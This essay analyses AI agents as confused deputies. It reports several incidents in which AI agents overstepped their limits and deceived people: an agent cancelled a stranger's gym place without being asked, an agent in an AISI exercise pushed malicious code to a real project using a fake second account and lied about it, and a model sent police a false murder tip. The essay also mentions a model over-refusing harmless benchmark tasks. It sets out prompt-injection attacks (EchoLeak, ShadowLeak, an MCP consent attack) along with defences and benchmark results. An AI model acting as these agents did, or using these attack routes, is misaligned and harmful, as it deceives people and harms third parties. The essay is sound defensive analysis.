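| Every documented operation, with its original inputs | 42 of 44 (95%) | 46 of 50 (92%) |
| One tool for each business task | 40 of 44 (91%) | 42 of 50 (84%) |
| A single tool that takes a plain-language query | 17 of 44 (39%) | 23 of 50 (46%) |

Much of the protection in the last row came from supporting fewer tasks. But Yang and Hu also compared the interfaces on the 21 tasks that all three supported, which corresponded to 17 of the flaws. The agent exploited 16 of these through the first interface, 15 through the second and nine through the third. The plain-language interface translated each query into a few values of fixed types and dropped whatever did not fit, so some hostile inputs never reached the server, while the ordinary task still worked.

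Many of the 44 flaws depend on a server mishandling a carefully written input and are not confused deputies. The 15 that Yang and Hu class as application logic are the closest to Hardy's case. In these, the server is the deputy, and it accepts a request that is valid in form but breaks a rule about ownership, role or the order of steps. Claude Code exploited 14 of the 15. A trusted component had attached the user's identity to every call, as the identity view recommends, but the server still needed to enforce the rule that the user was breaking, and it failed to do so.

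Yang and Hu chose the flaws and built the interfaces themselves, so the 91% figure is not an estimate for real services. Their comparison between script and agent is more informative, and it supports the view that a form would have done as much harm as the assistant in the Instagram case. Developers who put an agent in front of a server with a missing check should not count on the agent to supply it. However, the attacker in these tests was always the agent's own user, and Yang and Hu left out prompt injection.

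### An outsider's email in an employee's session

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching the mail and documents she can read. In 2025 the security firm Aim Security found that an outsider could use Copilot to steal data from her by sending a single email, an attack it called EchoLeak. When Copilot retrieved the email while answering one of her questions, it treated part of the text as instructions. It put other data from her session into a web address, which software fetched automatically, as it would to load an image. The attacker received the data without the employee clicking on anything.

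This is the invoice case in a commercial product. The employee asked the question and was entitled to see everything Copilot read, but the outsider's text determined which data Copilot looked for and where the data went. The system could not have made a comparison like the one Meta's code omitted, because it had no record of the outsider.

Here the model clearly shares the fault, because it would have leaked nothing if it had treated the email only as text to summarise. But *EchoLeak* (2025) describes how the attack also passed three other barriers that Microsoft had set up. A classifier that looked for injected instructions did not recognise the message. A filter that removed outside links missed one written in a less common format. A browser rule allowed automatic requests only to approved domains, but these included a Microsoft service that would fetch outside addresses.

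That last service was a confused deputy of the old kind, and its part in the attack required no language model. The browser rule allowed it because Microsoft ran it, and it used that permission to fetch an address an outsider had chosen. If Microsoft had stopped the service from fetching arbitrary addresses, the data could not have left by that route, even with Copilot fully under the outsider's control. Since even the most resistant models still fail occasionally, blocking the routes by which data can leave is probably more dependable than making the model more resistant, though a designer has to find every route.

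Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 on a common ten-point scale, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no known exploitation against customers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The evidence therefore comes from a controlled demonstration, whereas the Instagram attackers took real accounts.

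Blocking a channel through which data can leak is harder when an agent needs that channel for its work. The same analysis describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that browses the web and can also read a user's Gmail. An email contained hidden instructions to find private data in the inbox and visit a web address that included the data. The researchers reported that the attack succeeded every time in repeated controlled tests. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and her employer's monitoring might show no trace of the request.

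As with the agent that could both read a confidential file and send email, the danger comes from combining two abilities, here reading mail and visiting outside sites, and Deep Research needs both. A software rule could prevent the agent from putting anything from the inbox into the address of an outside site. This would stop the leak without requiring a judgement about whether the email was hostile, but it would also prevent the agent from searching the web for a product named in one of the user's messages when she wanted it to.

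### Consent given to another program

A confused deputy can also arise in the software that connects agents to services, before a model reads any input. In November 2024, Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. MCP's security guidance warns that proxy servers, which pass requests from many client programs to one outside service, can become confused deputies.

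Suppose a proxy connects several AI applications to a service that stores documents. The proxy uses the same fixed identifier with the service for every application. When a user first connects, the service prompts her to approve the proxy's access to her documents. She approves, and the service stores a cookie in her browser so that it can skip the prompt next time.

An attacker then registers his own application with the proxy, which accepts new applications automatically, and sends the user a link that starts a connection for that application. When she opens it, her browser sends the cookie to the service, which recognises the proxy's identifier and skips the consent screen. The proxy completes the connection and sends the authorisation code to the return address the attacker registered. He can then exchange the code for access to her documents.

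The attacker's application made the request, and the attacker chose where the authorization code would go. The proxy's authority came from the user's earlier consent. The service checked that she had approved the proxy, but it had no way to identify the application the proxy was now serving. Amazon's cross-account example has the same structure, with Example Corp in the proxy's place. Amazon's remedy was an identifier for each customer. The MCP guidance similarly requires the proxy to get the user's consent for each application before forwarding her to the service.

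A better model would not prevent this attack, because the attack requires only a browser, a cookie and a proxy that treats one consent as covering every application. The user acted reasonably when she approved the first connection.

### An agent that removed a stranger from a waiting list

A confused deputy does not require an attacker, and an agent can now find a missing check while working on an innocent task.

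Andrew Bird, head of AI at an Australian firm, wanted places in gym classes that filled up quickly. He used OpenClaw, software that lets a model act as an agent, with Anthropic's Claude as the model. According to The Indian Express' *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026), the agent found that the gym's booking software barely controlled what a member could do and accepted bookings well before they were due to open. Bird was fourth on one waiting list and asked whether he could move up. The agent tested whether it could cancel another member's place and removed the person at the top of the list. Bird told it to undo this, but it could not.

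Whether this case fits the definition depends on which program one treats as the deputy. The booking software fits well, because it held the gym's right to change anyone's place on the list and used that right for a member who was entitled to change only his own. The agent chose the target and made the request. A check that each member could cancel only his own place would have prevented the harm, whether a person or an agent sent the request.

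The agent itself fits the confused deputy pattern poorly, because nobody led it to use one party's rights for another. It was working for Bird throughout. Its fault was to treat his question as permission for a step that he had not asked for and that harmed a stranger. Calling the agent a confused deputy also would suggest the wrong remedy. Adding the check the gym lacked would protect other members, but it would not stop the agent from cancelling one of Bird's own bookings to try to help him. The account is Bird's own, and one incident is little evidence of how often agents behave like this.

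Login codes can give an agent similar excess authority without a flaw in anybody's software. Many websites email a code to confirm that the person logging in controls the mailbox. An agent with permission to read the mailbox can therefore log in to any account that relies on such codes alone, even if its user didn't think of this when she connected her mail. If the agent reads a code to finish a task she gave it, it is using her authority for her own request and is not a confused deputy, though it may be using more authority than she meant to give it. If an email from a stranger had prompted the login, the agent would be a confused deputy, even with the same permissions.

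Developers have handled this differently. 字母榜's *验证码拦不住个人Agent了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, recounts that in late September OpenAI's personal agent, Dot, left a user to read and enter a login code himself, although he had given it access to his mailbox. On 8 November OpenAI announced that Dot could use emailed codes once the user allows it, either for a single login or for all future ones. Some users asked whether the lasting permission could be limited to one website and one account. Meta's agent, Muse, can leave the login to a password manager, which fills in the username, password and code without showing them to Muse. Misleading text could then still make Muse misuse an account that is already open, but could not make it reveal a password it has never seen.

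## Whether capabilities still protect a deputy that interprets language

An agent that never sees a password still decides what to do with an account it is logged in to, and such decisions are the hard case for the capability view. Hardy's compiler never chose where its debugging output went. The user supplied the destination, and in Hardy's repair the user supplies it as a capability. An agent often starts with only a one-sentence request and has to find the target itself, sometimes in text that an outsider wrote.

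Suppose a user asks an agent to send a draft budget to the client whose address is in the notes of Tuesday's meeting. She cannot give the agent a reference to the client's mailbox, because finding the address is part of the task. She could give it a reference that sends mail to any address, but the agent would then hold a broad right and take the recipient's address from text, as the compiler took a file name. A reference that reaches only her existing contacts would be safer, but the client may not be among them. She could also look up the address and select it herself, as in a file chooser, but she would then be doing part of the agent's work.

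An agent is also worse than a program at keeping two references apart. The compiler's code fixed when to use each one, but a model selects a reference for each purpose at each step. Even if nobody can forge the references, an outsider's text can influence which one the agent uses.

### The tools on the menu

Agent developers often use "capability" to mean a tool that their framework lets the model see and call. Mellafe Zuvic uses "capability gating" for choosing which tools to make available. A refund tool may let the model refund any amount to any customer, so the right it grants is not limited to a particular payment. That right is as broad as the compiler's home files license, and the tool is not a capability in Hardy's sense. "Tool exposure" is a clearer name for making such tools available.

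In June 2026 Mellafe Zuvic published an audit of what three such libraries check beyond the menu of tools. LangChain, with its companion LangGraph, and LlamaIndex are general frameworks, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit connects agents to the payment company Stripe. He read specific versions of their public source code to see what happens after the model calls a tool and before the tool runs.

By default, LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit don't check whether the values in a call are permitted. LangChain finds the tool by name, usually confirms that the values have the right form, and runs it. LlamaIndex confirms that a tool of that name exists and passes on the model's values. Stripe's toolkit has a list of permitted actions and works with a restricted key, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount, currency and customer the model supplied. A developer can add a check or a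 human reviewer. Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the gap by giving LangChain a fixed call that changed a simulated shop's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain made the change.

The audit does not cover any checks that Stripe may run on its own servers. Mellafe Zuvic does not call the gap a vulnerability in the libraries, since their designers leave this check to whoever builds the agent. That division of labour is fair as long as the builder knows about it, but a builder who has carefully chosen a small set of tools may well think no further check is needed.

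### A check on every call

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, is an ordinary program that sits between the model and its tools. It takes each proposed call through five stages.

1. **Scope.** ScopeGate refuses any tool that the operator's policy does not list.
2. **Authorization.** Where the policy restricts a value, such as a payout account, ScopeGate refuses anything outside the operator's list.
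3. **Money ceiling.** The amount must be an ordinary number between zero and a set limit.
4. **Idempotency.** Where the policy requires it, a call with outside effects must come with a key that identifies the operation, which helps to stop a repeated request from paying twice. The key comes from the surrounding software, not from the model.
5. **Default deny.** ScopeGate allows only calls that have passed every stage, and it treats its own errors as refusals.

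The third stage is worded exactly as it is because of a mistake in an early version, which rejected a call only if its amount was larger than the ceiling. The special computer value meaning "not a number" is never larger than anything, so a call with that value as its amount got through.

Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate with 48 fixed attempts to bypass it, including misspelled tool names, invisible characters and odd amounts, and ScopeGate blocked them all. He then had another model, GLM-5.2, attack it for 40 rounds and told the model why each call had failed. The model made 29 unauthorised attempts, and ScopeGate refused them all. In a separate test, it allowed all ten legitimate calls. A failure rate would mean little here because ScopeGate returns the same result for the same call every time. An untested call might still get through, and one author working with simulated payments can test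 only a limited number.

The operator has to write the rules without using any model output, because otherwise an injected message could change the rule along with the call. This is easy for a shop with one payout account. A company that pays 200 suppliers would have to list all 200 accounts, and an email could still lead the agent to pay the wrong supplier, or to overpay the right one, as long as the amount stayed under the ceiling. The narrower license at Tymshare had the same weakness. For the draft budget, the operator cannot list the client's address in advance, because nobody knows it until the agent has read the notes.

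### A plan made before the agent reads anything

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), prevents any model that reads outside text from choosing the agent's actions. It builds on Simon Willison's earlier idea of dividing an agent between two models. With the draft budget, it would work as follows.

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and nothing else. It writes a short program that opens Tuesday's notes, extracts the client's address, fetches the budget and sends it to that address.
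2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the text of the notes in a variable that the planning model never sees.
3. A second, "quarantined" model reads the notes. It has no tools and can only return a value of the kind the program asked for, here an email address.
4. The interpreter labels the address with its sources, which are the notes and the quarantined model. Labels also record who may read a value.
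5. Before it sends the message, the interpreter applies a rule to the call, its values and their labels, and the rule allows or refuses the call.

Suppose an outsider adds a line to the notes that says to forward the payroll file as well. The line may mislead the quarantined model, but that model has no tools, and no step in the program accesses the payroll file. If the outsider instead replaces the client's address with his own, the program runs as planned and sends him the budget, unless the rule in the last step stops it.

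CaMeL therefore leaves the outsider in roughly the same position as Hardy's user. He can only supply a name, because code has fixed the action. The label also records who chose the target, which Tymshare's operating system did not do. Debenedetti and colleagues call these labels "capabilities", which adds to the confusion, because a label only holds information for a rule to check and grants no right itself.

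The rule still has to specify whether to trust an address from the notes. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar plan, in which an agent reads a chat channel, extracts Bob's email address and sends him a message. It also gives a sample rule that forbids direct messages to untrusted recipients, which would block the plan even without an attacker because Bob's address comes from the quarantined model. The system checks such rules before the program runs, so the user finds out early. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) makes the same point mathematically. In its version of CaMeL, an injected sentence cannot change a message's subject or body, but the recipient's address comes from an untrusted email and keeps its untrusted label.

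A less strict rule could allow the message if the client can already read the budget under its sharing settings. This would work for the second draft, but for the first the system has to refuse, trust the notes or ask the user.

### What the separation costs

The planning model has to write its program without seeing the data. If the notes turn out to list two clients, or a tool returns results in an unexpected form, the program may fail where an ordinary agent would adjust. Researchers have measured this drawback on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 harmless tasks in a simulated office, bank, chat service and travel agency, and 949 versions of them with a planted attack.

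Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, a model from Alibaba. No attacks succeeded, whereas 21.2% did without protection, but the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 66.3% to 43.1%. On a sample of 200 cases, the average time rose from 6.3 to 81.7 seconds. Li and colleagues were comparing CaMeL with their own system, so they had no reason to tune CaMeL carefully.

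Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, had the opposite interest, since one of them, Ilia Shumailov, also helped to design CaMeL. On 112 professional tasks from another benchmark, AssetOpsBench, they found an average loss of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The two teams' figures for the full loss are surprisingly close, given the different tasks and models, and the loss seems to shrink as models get better at writing programs. But Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any rules for its last step, so the 13.4-point loss comes from the separation alone. With a rule about recipients, the agent would refuse some further tasks.

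The benefit also shrinks as models improve. In a version of AgentDojo that Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted for several agents, none of the 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 without CaMeL, while 36.1% succeeded against GPT-4.1. They warn that GPT-5.5's score may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark, and the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues give good reason to take that warning seriously. Still, a company that adds CaMeL to a strong model would give up more than a tenth of its completed tasks to prevent failures that no longer appear in a standard test.

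CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. An attacker had planted a request in the applicant database to send the data to an outside email address. The first two agents handled the request as data. The coordinating agent then included the summary, with the planted request, in its instruction to the agent that sends messages. That agent's planning model treated the instruction as coming from its user and added a step that emailed the data to the attacker.

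This is the hand-over problem from the invoice case. Peters-Gill and colleagues fix it by giving agents one channel for instructions and another for values, with an interpreter that keeps anything from a tool out of the instruction channel. Across the five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases with no protection, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and none with the two channels. Adding the second channel lowered scores on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

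### Rules about where a value came from

CaMeL's labels are a form of provenance tracking, which Rajani and colleagues had proposed for ordinary programs in 2016. A system can keep the labels and drop the planning model. The agent then reads freely and revises its plan as usual, while software checks the origin of the values in each call. Security researchers call the general method information-flow control. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a system called Fides that tracks the integrity and confidentiality of data throughout an agent's work. Integrity concerns who could have influenced a value, and confidentiality concerns who may receive it. A policy can make exceptions to both, by letting a less trusted value influence a protected decision or by releasing restricted data.

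The exceptions matter most for the draft budget. Zhou and Zhang distinguish a source that supplies evidence from one that has authority to decide. A company directory may establish which address belongs to Alice, whom the user has already named as a recipient. An instruction in a document to copy in Bob would add a recipient, which the document has no authority to do, however relevant the rest of its contents are. So the agent may take the client's address from the meeting notes only because the user said it should. The software has to record both that permission and who could edit the notes.

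Limiting the form of an answer does not remove the problem. Zhou and Zhang describe a source that may answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether a draft is approved for external release. The answer carries very little information, but it determines whether confidential data leaves the organisation.

Li and colleagues' own system, ToolFence, relies heavily on checking where values come from. A model that sees only the user's request and the tools' specifications writes a list of permitted calls, and states for each sensitive value whether it must come from the request or from a named source. Ordinary software then enforces the list. In a test with Llama 3.3 70B, attacks succeeded 5.1% of the time. Removing only the checks on values raised the rate to 24.0%.

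### Tokens for single calls

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026), presented in the autumn, combines provenance tracking with something closer to Hardy's capabilities. The agent proposes a call and declares its purpose. A policy engine checks the proposal against the developer's rules and, if it passes, issues a signed token for that action on that resource. A gateway verifies the token before the tool runs. In the paper's banking example, a token to send money expires after 30 seconds and works once, and the agent can get one only if it already holds a valid token for checking the balance. The declared purpose is weak evidence because the model supplies it, but it stops the agent from using a token for a different purpose.

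The token resembles a capability, but Hardy's user handed over a reference he already held, whereas AgentCap issues the token after the agent has chosen the target. An agent that has taken an attacker's account number from an email will ask for a token to pay that account, and the token's signature does not prevent this. The protection comes from the engine's check on the recipient, which refuses any protected value that appears only in untrusted text and accepts one that also appears in the user's request or in a field the developer trusts. In the draft budget example, AgentCap would refuse the client's address unless the developer had marked the meeting notes as trusted, in which case it would also accept an address that an attacker had put in them.

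The table gives these systems' results on AgentDojo. The developers of AgentCap and ToolFence tested their own systems, and Li and colleagues tested CaMeL.

| System and model | Change in harmless tasks completed (points) | Attack success without it | Attack success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, Qwen3-max | −23.2 | 21.2% | 0.0% |
| CaMeL, Llama 3.3 70B | −22.7 | 15.5% | 0.0% |
| ToolFence, Qwen3-max | −2.0 | 21.2% | 0.0% |
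| AgentCap, GPT-4o | −3.1 | 45.6% | 5.1% |
| AgentCap, GPT-5.4 | −7.2 | 33.2% | 0.0% |

On these figures, checking origins without a fixed plan causes far fewer tasks to fail and stops nearly as many attacks. Part of AgentCap's advantage may come from its rules, which Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote from the tools' specifications and the descriptions of the benchmark's own tasks. They froze the rules before the tests and included nothing about particular attacks. But they had the task descriptions in advance, and a company rarely has a list of everything its staff will ask for. The two researchers also tested Progent, in which a model writes the rules for each task. With GPT-4o, Progent completed 68.0% of the harmless tasks and AgentCap 78.4%, because Progent's rules often blocked legitimate values that the model had not anticipated.

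In some of the attacks that still worked with GPT-4o, the attacker wanted only a misleading answer, which involves no tool call. In others, the attacker supplied a value that the rules did not protect, or one that arrived through a field nobody had labelled.

### Grants that shrink as agents pass them on

*DelegateGuard* applies attenuation to the invoice problem. Each grant lists its holder, its purpose, the kinds of data, operations and destinations it permits, and how many more times the holder may delegate. An agent that hands over part of a job can only pass on a narrower grant, and if the user cancels the task, every grant derived from it stops working. The paper's main example is a confidential contract containing a hidden instruction to send certain clauses to an outside web address. The agent that formats the summary may send text only to the user, so the software refuses the transfer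 even if the instruction fools the agent.

In a simulation with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that nearly always followed planted instructions, data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without these grants and in 9 with them. The agents completed all 45 harmless tasks, partly because each of the five kinds of job had exactly one legitimate destination and a template supplied the right grant.

All nine leaks came from code review, where the agent had to post a comment that outsiders could read. *DelegateGuard* includes a short proof that no grant of this type can block such leaks without also blocking useful comments. The software decides based on the holder, purpose, operation, label and destination, so two comments that match on all five get the same decision, even if one contains a useful remark and the other an unpublished security flaw. Telling them apart requires reading the comments. A filter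 that blocked any message containing the secret stopped every leak, but in a separate series of runs it let only 20% of the harmless tasks finish, since most of them legitimately sent protected data to the user or to an internal record.

A single mistake in the first grant can undo most of the protection. When the researchers added one outside web address to the grant for convenience, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded, even though the software enforced every rule correctly.

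### When software shortens the agent's history

Systems such as Progent base the grant on the user's request, so they have to know which words are the user's. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, found that this distinction is lost in long sessions. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session approaches the limit, the agent's software has a model summarise the earlier conversation and continues from the summary. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic summaries in two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and in every case the software inserted the summary as a message from the user.

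In one example, a user asks a banking agent what she spent in March, and one of the transactions contains an instruction to pay an attacker. Progent blocks the payment because answering her question does not require one. A summary then lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. When the user next writes, Progent treats the summary as her request and produces a new grant that allows exactly one payment, to the attacker's account.

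Fei and colleagues had Progent write a new grant for each request instead of the standard one per session. The change was reasonable, because the agent completed the second task in 41 of 60 sessions with a new grant for each request, but in only 7 of 60 with a single fixed grant. However, it also made the system vulnerable to the summary.

When the best current models write a summary, they often flag a planted instruction but rarely flag a planted fact. In another test, the user had stated whom to pay, and an attacker's notice presented a different account number as a fact. When the user later asked the agent to pay the rent, grants written from the summary allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one rule-writing model and 59% with another. Grants written from the user's own words never allowed that payment.

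Fei and colleagues prove that better summaries cannot fully solve this. Let p be the chance that a system allows a payment to the account in a genuine record, and q the chance that it allows one to the account in a forged record. If the system sees only text, with no evidence of who wrote it, p − q cannot exceed the statistical distance between genuine and forged records, which is 0 if they cannot be told apart and 1 if they always can. If the forgery is perfect, p equals q, so the system refuses forged accounts only as often as genuine ones.

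The fix is to mark each of the user's messages with a cryptographic code when it arrives. Once the history has been summarized, the agent works from the summary, but the rule-writing model receives only the user's messages, complete and in order. If any are missing or altered, the model receives nothing and the agent is not allowed to act. In 40 attacked sessions with this fix, no attacker's action went through.

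The fix protects an account that the user has named. If she leaves the choice to a document, as with the client's address, the system cannot check that choice against her own words, and Fei and colleagues show that their limit applies again. The system can then do better only by verifying the document's source, for example by accepting addresses from a client database that outsiders cannot edit. For a deputy that reads, capabilities can keep the user's choice intact until it is used, but they cannot make the choice for her.

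### Choices that a grant leaves open

A valid grant can still allow a harmful decision, as with the CV containing a hidden sentence in David C's recruiter example. CaMeL would let the quarantined model read the CV and return a score, and the program would invite everyone above a certain mark. The hidden sentence could not add a step to the program, but it could raise the score enough to get the candidate an interview. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this kind of influence branch steering, and they accept it because the plan already contained both outcomes.

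A rule about origins also cannot help when the user has adopted the attacker's value as her own. In one test, ToolFence wrongly allowed five of 285 unauthorised calls, all from a single task in which the user herself gave the attacker's account number in her request, as that of her "new landlord".

For other tasks, the necessary permissions can't all be listed in advance. When Li and colleagues stopped ToolFence from adding permissions during a task, the agent completed 35.8% of its tasks under attack, compared with 44.3% for the full system and 40.1% with no protection. The original list had left out steps the agent turned out to need. ToolFence normally fills such gaps by asking a separate model whether the extra step is necessary, so a model again makes part of the decision, and an attacker can try to convince it that a malicious step is necessary. On AgentLAB, a benchmark whose attacks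 spread their instructions over many records, 29.4% of attacks succeeded against ToolFence with Qwen3-max and 35.2% against CaMeL.

The permissions an agent needs also depend on how it does the task. Zhou and Zhang compare two ways to prepare the same report. The agent can process approved records on the company's own machine, or it can send a larger set of data to an outside analysis service. Every permission in the second plan may be necessary for that plan, in which case a tool that trims unused permissions would remove nothing. They suggest that an agent should look for an adequate plan that works with its existing permissions before it asks for more.

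The systems also differ in who writes the rules. The operator writes them in ScopeGate, the developer in AgentCap, and a model in Progent and ToolFence. People can write rules that are too strict or too loose. An automatic check of AgentCap's rules for a customer-service agent found that two of them conflicted, so the agent could never delete a customer's record. Without the check, nobody would have noticed until a customer asked for a deletion. Rules written by a model take less work and can be tailored to the task, but they repeat any misunderstanding the model had of the request. A company with a few high-risk operations, such as payments, can probably write the rules for those by hand and leave the rest of the agent's work loosely controlled.

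### What a decisive test would measure

It is unclear from the published figures whether improving the deputy's judgement works better than restricting its grants, because the tests differ in their models, attacks and rules. In Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's test, 33.2% of AgentDojo's attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 with its reasoning switched off, while none succeeded against GPT-5.5 in the multi-agent version. AgentDojo may also be becoming less useful as a benchmark. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the benchmark's 97 harmless tasks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that the model associated the test environment with attacks.

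A better test would run the same models on the same unfamiliar tasks in three ways: alone, with a check on each call, and with CaMeL's fixed plan. People who had seen neither the tasks nor the attacks would write the rules, as they would in a company. The attackers would know the rules and adapt to them. The researchers would count completed tasks, successful attacks and the times the system had to ask the user.

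Sampling alone would not be enough to rule out rare failures. Zero successes in 949 attacks is still consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.4%. To show a rate below one in 20,000, which a company might want for an agent that handles large payments, researchers would need about 60,000 independent attacks without a success. For the fixed checks, a shorter way is to examine the unauthorised effects that a system still permits, which Zhou and Zhang recommend in addition to examining what the agent did in the test. An auditor can list every account the agent could pay, whatever the model does, by reading ScopeGate's rules, but not by examining the model's training.

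Evaluators should also separate the results by where the target came from. When the user names the target, or it comes from a record that outsiders cannot edit, grants should stop nearly all attacks on the choice of target while the agent completes almost as many tasks. If they did not, the capability view would be failing in the cases it is supposed to handle. The dispute is over cases where the target comes only from an outsider's text. If a well-trained model completes more of these tasks than the checked systems and lets through no more attacks, developers would do better to rely on its judgement for them. If adaptive attackers still succeed often, the agent should not choose such targets alone.

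## People who use their rights for an AI agent

An operator who does not trust an agent with a right can withhold it, but an agent that can write to people may still get someone who has that right to act for it. This reverses the roles in the earlier cases, making the agent the requester and a person with a login or an official position the deputy.

Such an agent has authority without permission, like Bob in Miller and Shapiro's password file example. The example works whether Alice is a program or a person. But Hardy wrote about programs, and few writers on AI agents call the person a deputy. They usually describe persuasion or social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access or breaking a rule. Treating the person as a deputy in the cases below is an inference from the older analysis.

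People can use their rights for an AI agent without becoming confused deputies. CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* describes Claudius, an agent that runs vending machines in Anthropic's offices. Claudius finds suppliers and orders goods, while staff review its purchase requests and stock the fridge. This is fine as long as the staff know what they are buying and have a reason to agree. The confused deputy problem arises when the agent's words lead someone to use a right for something it was never meant for.

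### An agent that may propose code but not merge it

In an open-source project, anyone can propose a change to the code, but only the maintainers can merge it into the software that other people install. Suppose a company lets its agent propose changes but gives it no right to merge them anywhere. An auditor who reads the agent's permissions will conclude that it cannot alter any project.

Suppose the agent writes to 100 maintainers, each of a different project, and each has an independent 2% chance of being talked into merging a harmful change. The chance that all of them refuse is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the chance that at least one merges is about 87%, even though the agent's permissions never changed. The agent would have better than even odds after 35 maintainers. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody has measured how often maintainers give in.

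The chance of at least one merge depends on how the 2% arises. If some maintainers are more gullible than others but the average stays at 2%, that chance goes up, as long as they still decide independently. In the extreme case, two maintainers merge anything, the other 98 merge nothing harmful, and the agent is certain to succeed. But the maintainers may all react to the same story. If the story has a 2% chance of fooling everyone and otherwise fools no one, the chance of any merge is only 2%, although a success would infect all 100 projects.

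As at Tymshare, the system checks the rights of whoever performs the final act. The agent supplies the code and picks the project, and the hosting site checks that the person who merges the code is a maintainer, but not who wanted the change. Unlike the compiler, which wrote to whatever file the user named, the maintainer has to agree.

### An attempt on a real project

In July 2026 an agent tried this on a real maintainer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running cyber security exercises on two simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

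The worst sequence began when the agent noticed that a real developer's email address used a domain it had already seen in its test environment, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The agent wrongly inferred that infecting the developer's software would get it into the network it was supposed to attack. It opened an account on GitHub, which hosted the project, and proposed a change containing a dropper, a small program that installs other malicious software.

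Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, saw the proposal and warned the maintainer. The agent altered the code, denied that it had done anything harmful and kept pressing for the merge. It also posted from a second account, posing as a user of the software who had reviewed the change. According to a summary of the model's reasoning in AISI's technical report, which Willison reproduces, the agent planned to post this comment a few minutes after its own reply so that it would look independent. The agent then used the first account to thank the second for its verification.

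Demir told Reuters that he had not realised he was arguing with an AI agent, and that its replies made him doubt his conclusion. He ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help evaluate it and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer closed the request.

The agent also tried to bypass the maintainer's judgement. It hid instructions for the developer's coding agent in a bug report, and it left a false notice telling other AI agents that the change was already approved. Either would have made a program the deputy, so the same campaign tried to use both people and programs as deputies.

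AISI credits a human maintainer with catching and refusing the code, and separately mentions that a member of the public tested it. SC Media's fuller account suggests that the member of the public did much of the work of catching it. The refusal is less reassuring because the maintainer, who had the right to merge the code, had help from a stranger who happened to look. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

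The incident shows that an agent can attempt this without being told to deceive anyone, but it is poor evidence of how often agents would. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It had not told them to leave real people alone. In some runs, the wrong prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules, although agents also misbehaved in runs with the right prompt. Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under these conditions. AISI cannot yet say whether the agent understood that its targets were real.

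Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, about a fifth, included at least one such action. The runs were not independent, though, because later agents found and reused accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left on GitHub. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The case is also weak evidence about the 2% in the example, because one refusal is consistent with almost any success rate.

### A false tip to the police

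On 18 July, a week before the attack on the maintainer, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which had a form for tips. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the model's instructions from Anthropic's October report. The instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

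In a tip to the police, the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page. The page described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The model asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields blank.

Anyone may submit a tip, so the agent did not exceed the site's rules on access. The rights at stake were the investigators' powers to question people and search premises, which they never used. The police found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and nobody had forwarded it (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website*, 2026), so no deputy acted in this case. Officials have not explained why the tip went to spam, so it is unclear whether a better-written one would have reached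 a detective.

Anthropic found the submission on 28 September, 72 days after the event, and told the police on 7 October. The department called the delay unacceptable. On the day Anthropic published its report, US officials said that AI companies must now tell affected parties about such incidents, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*.

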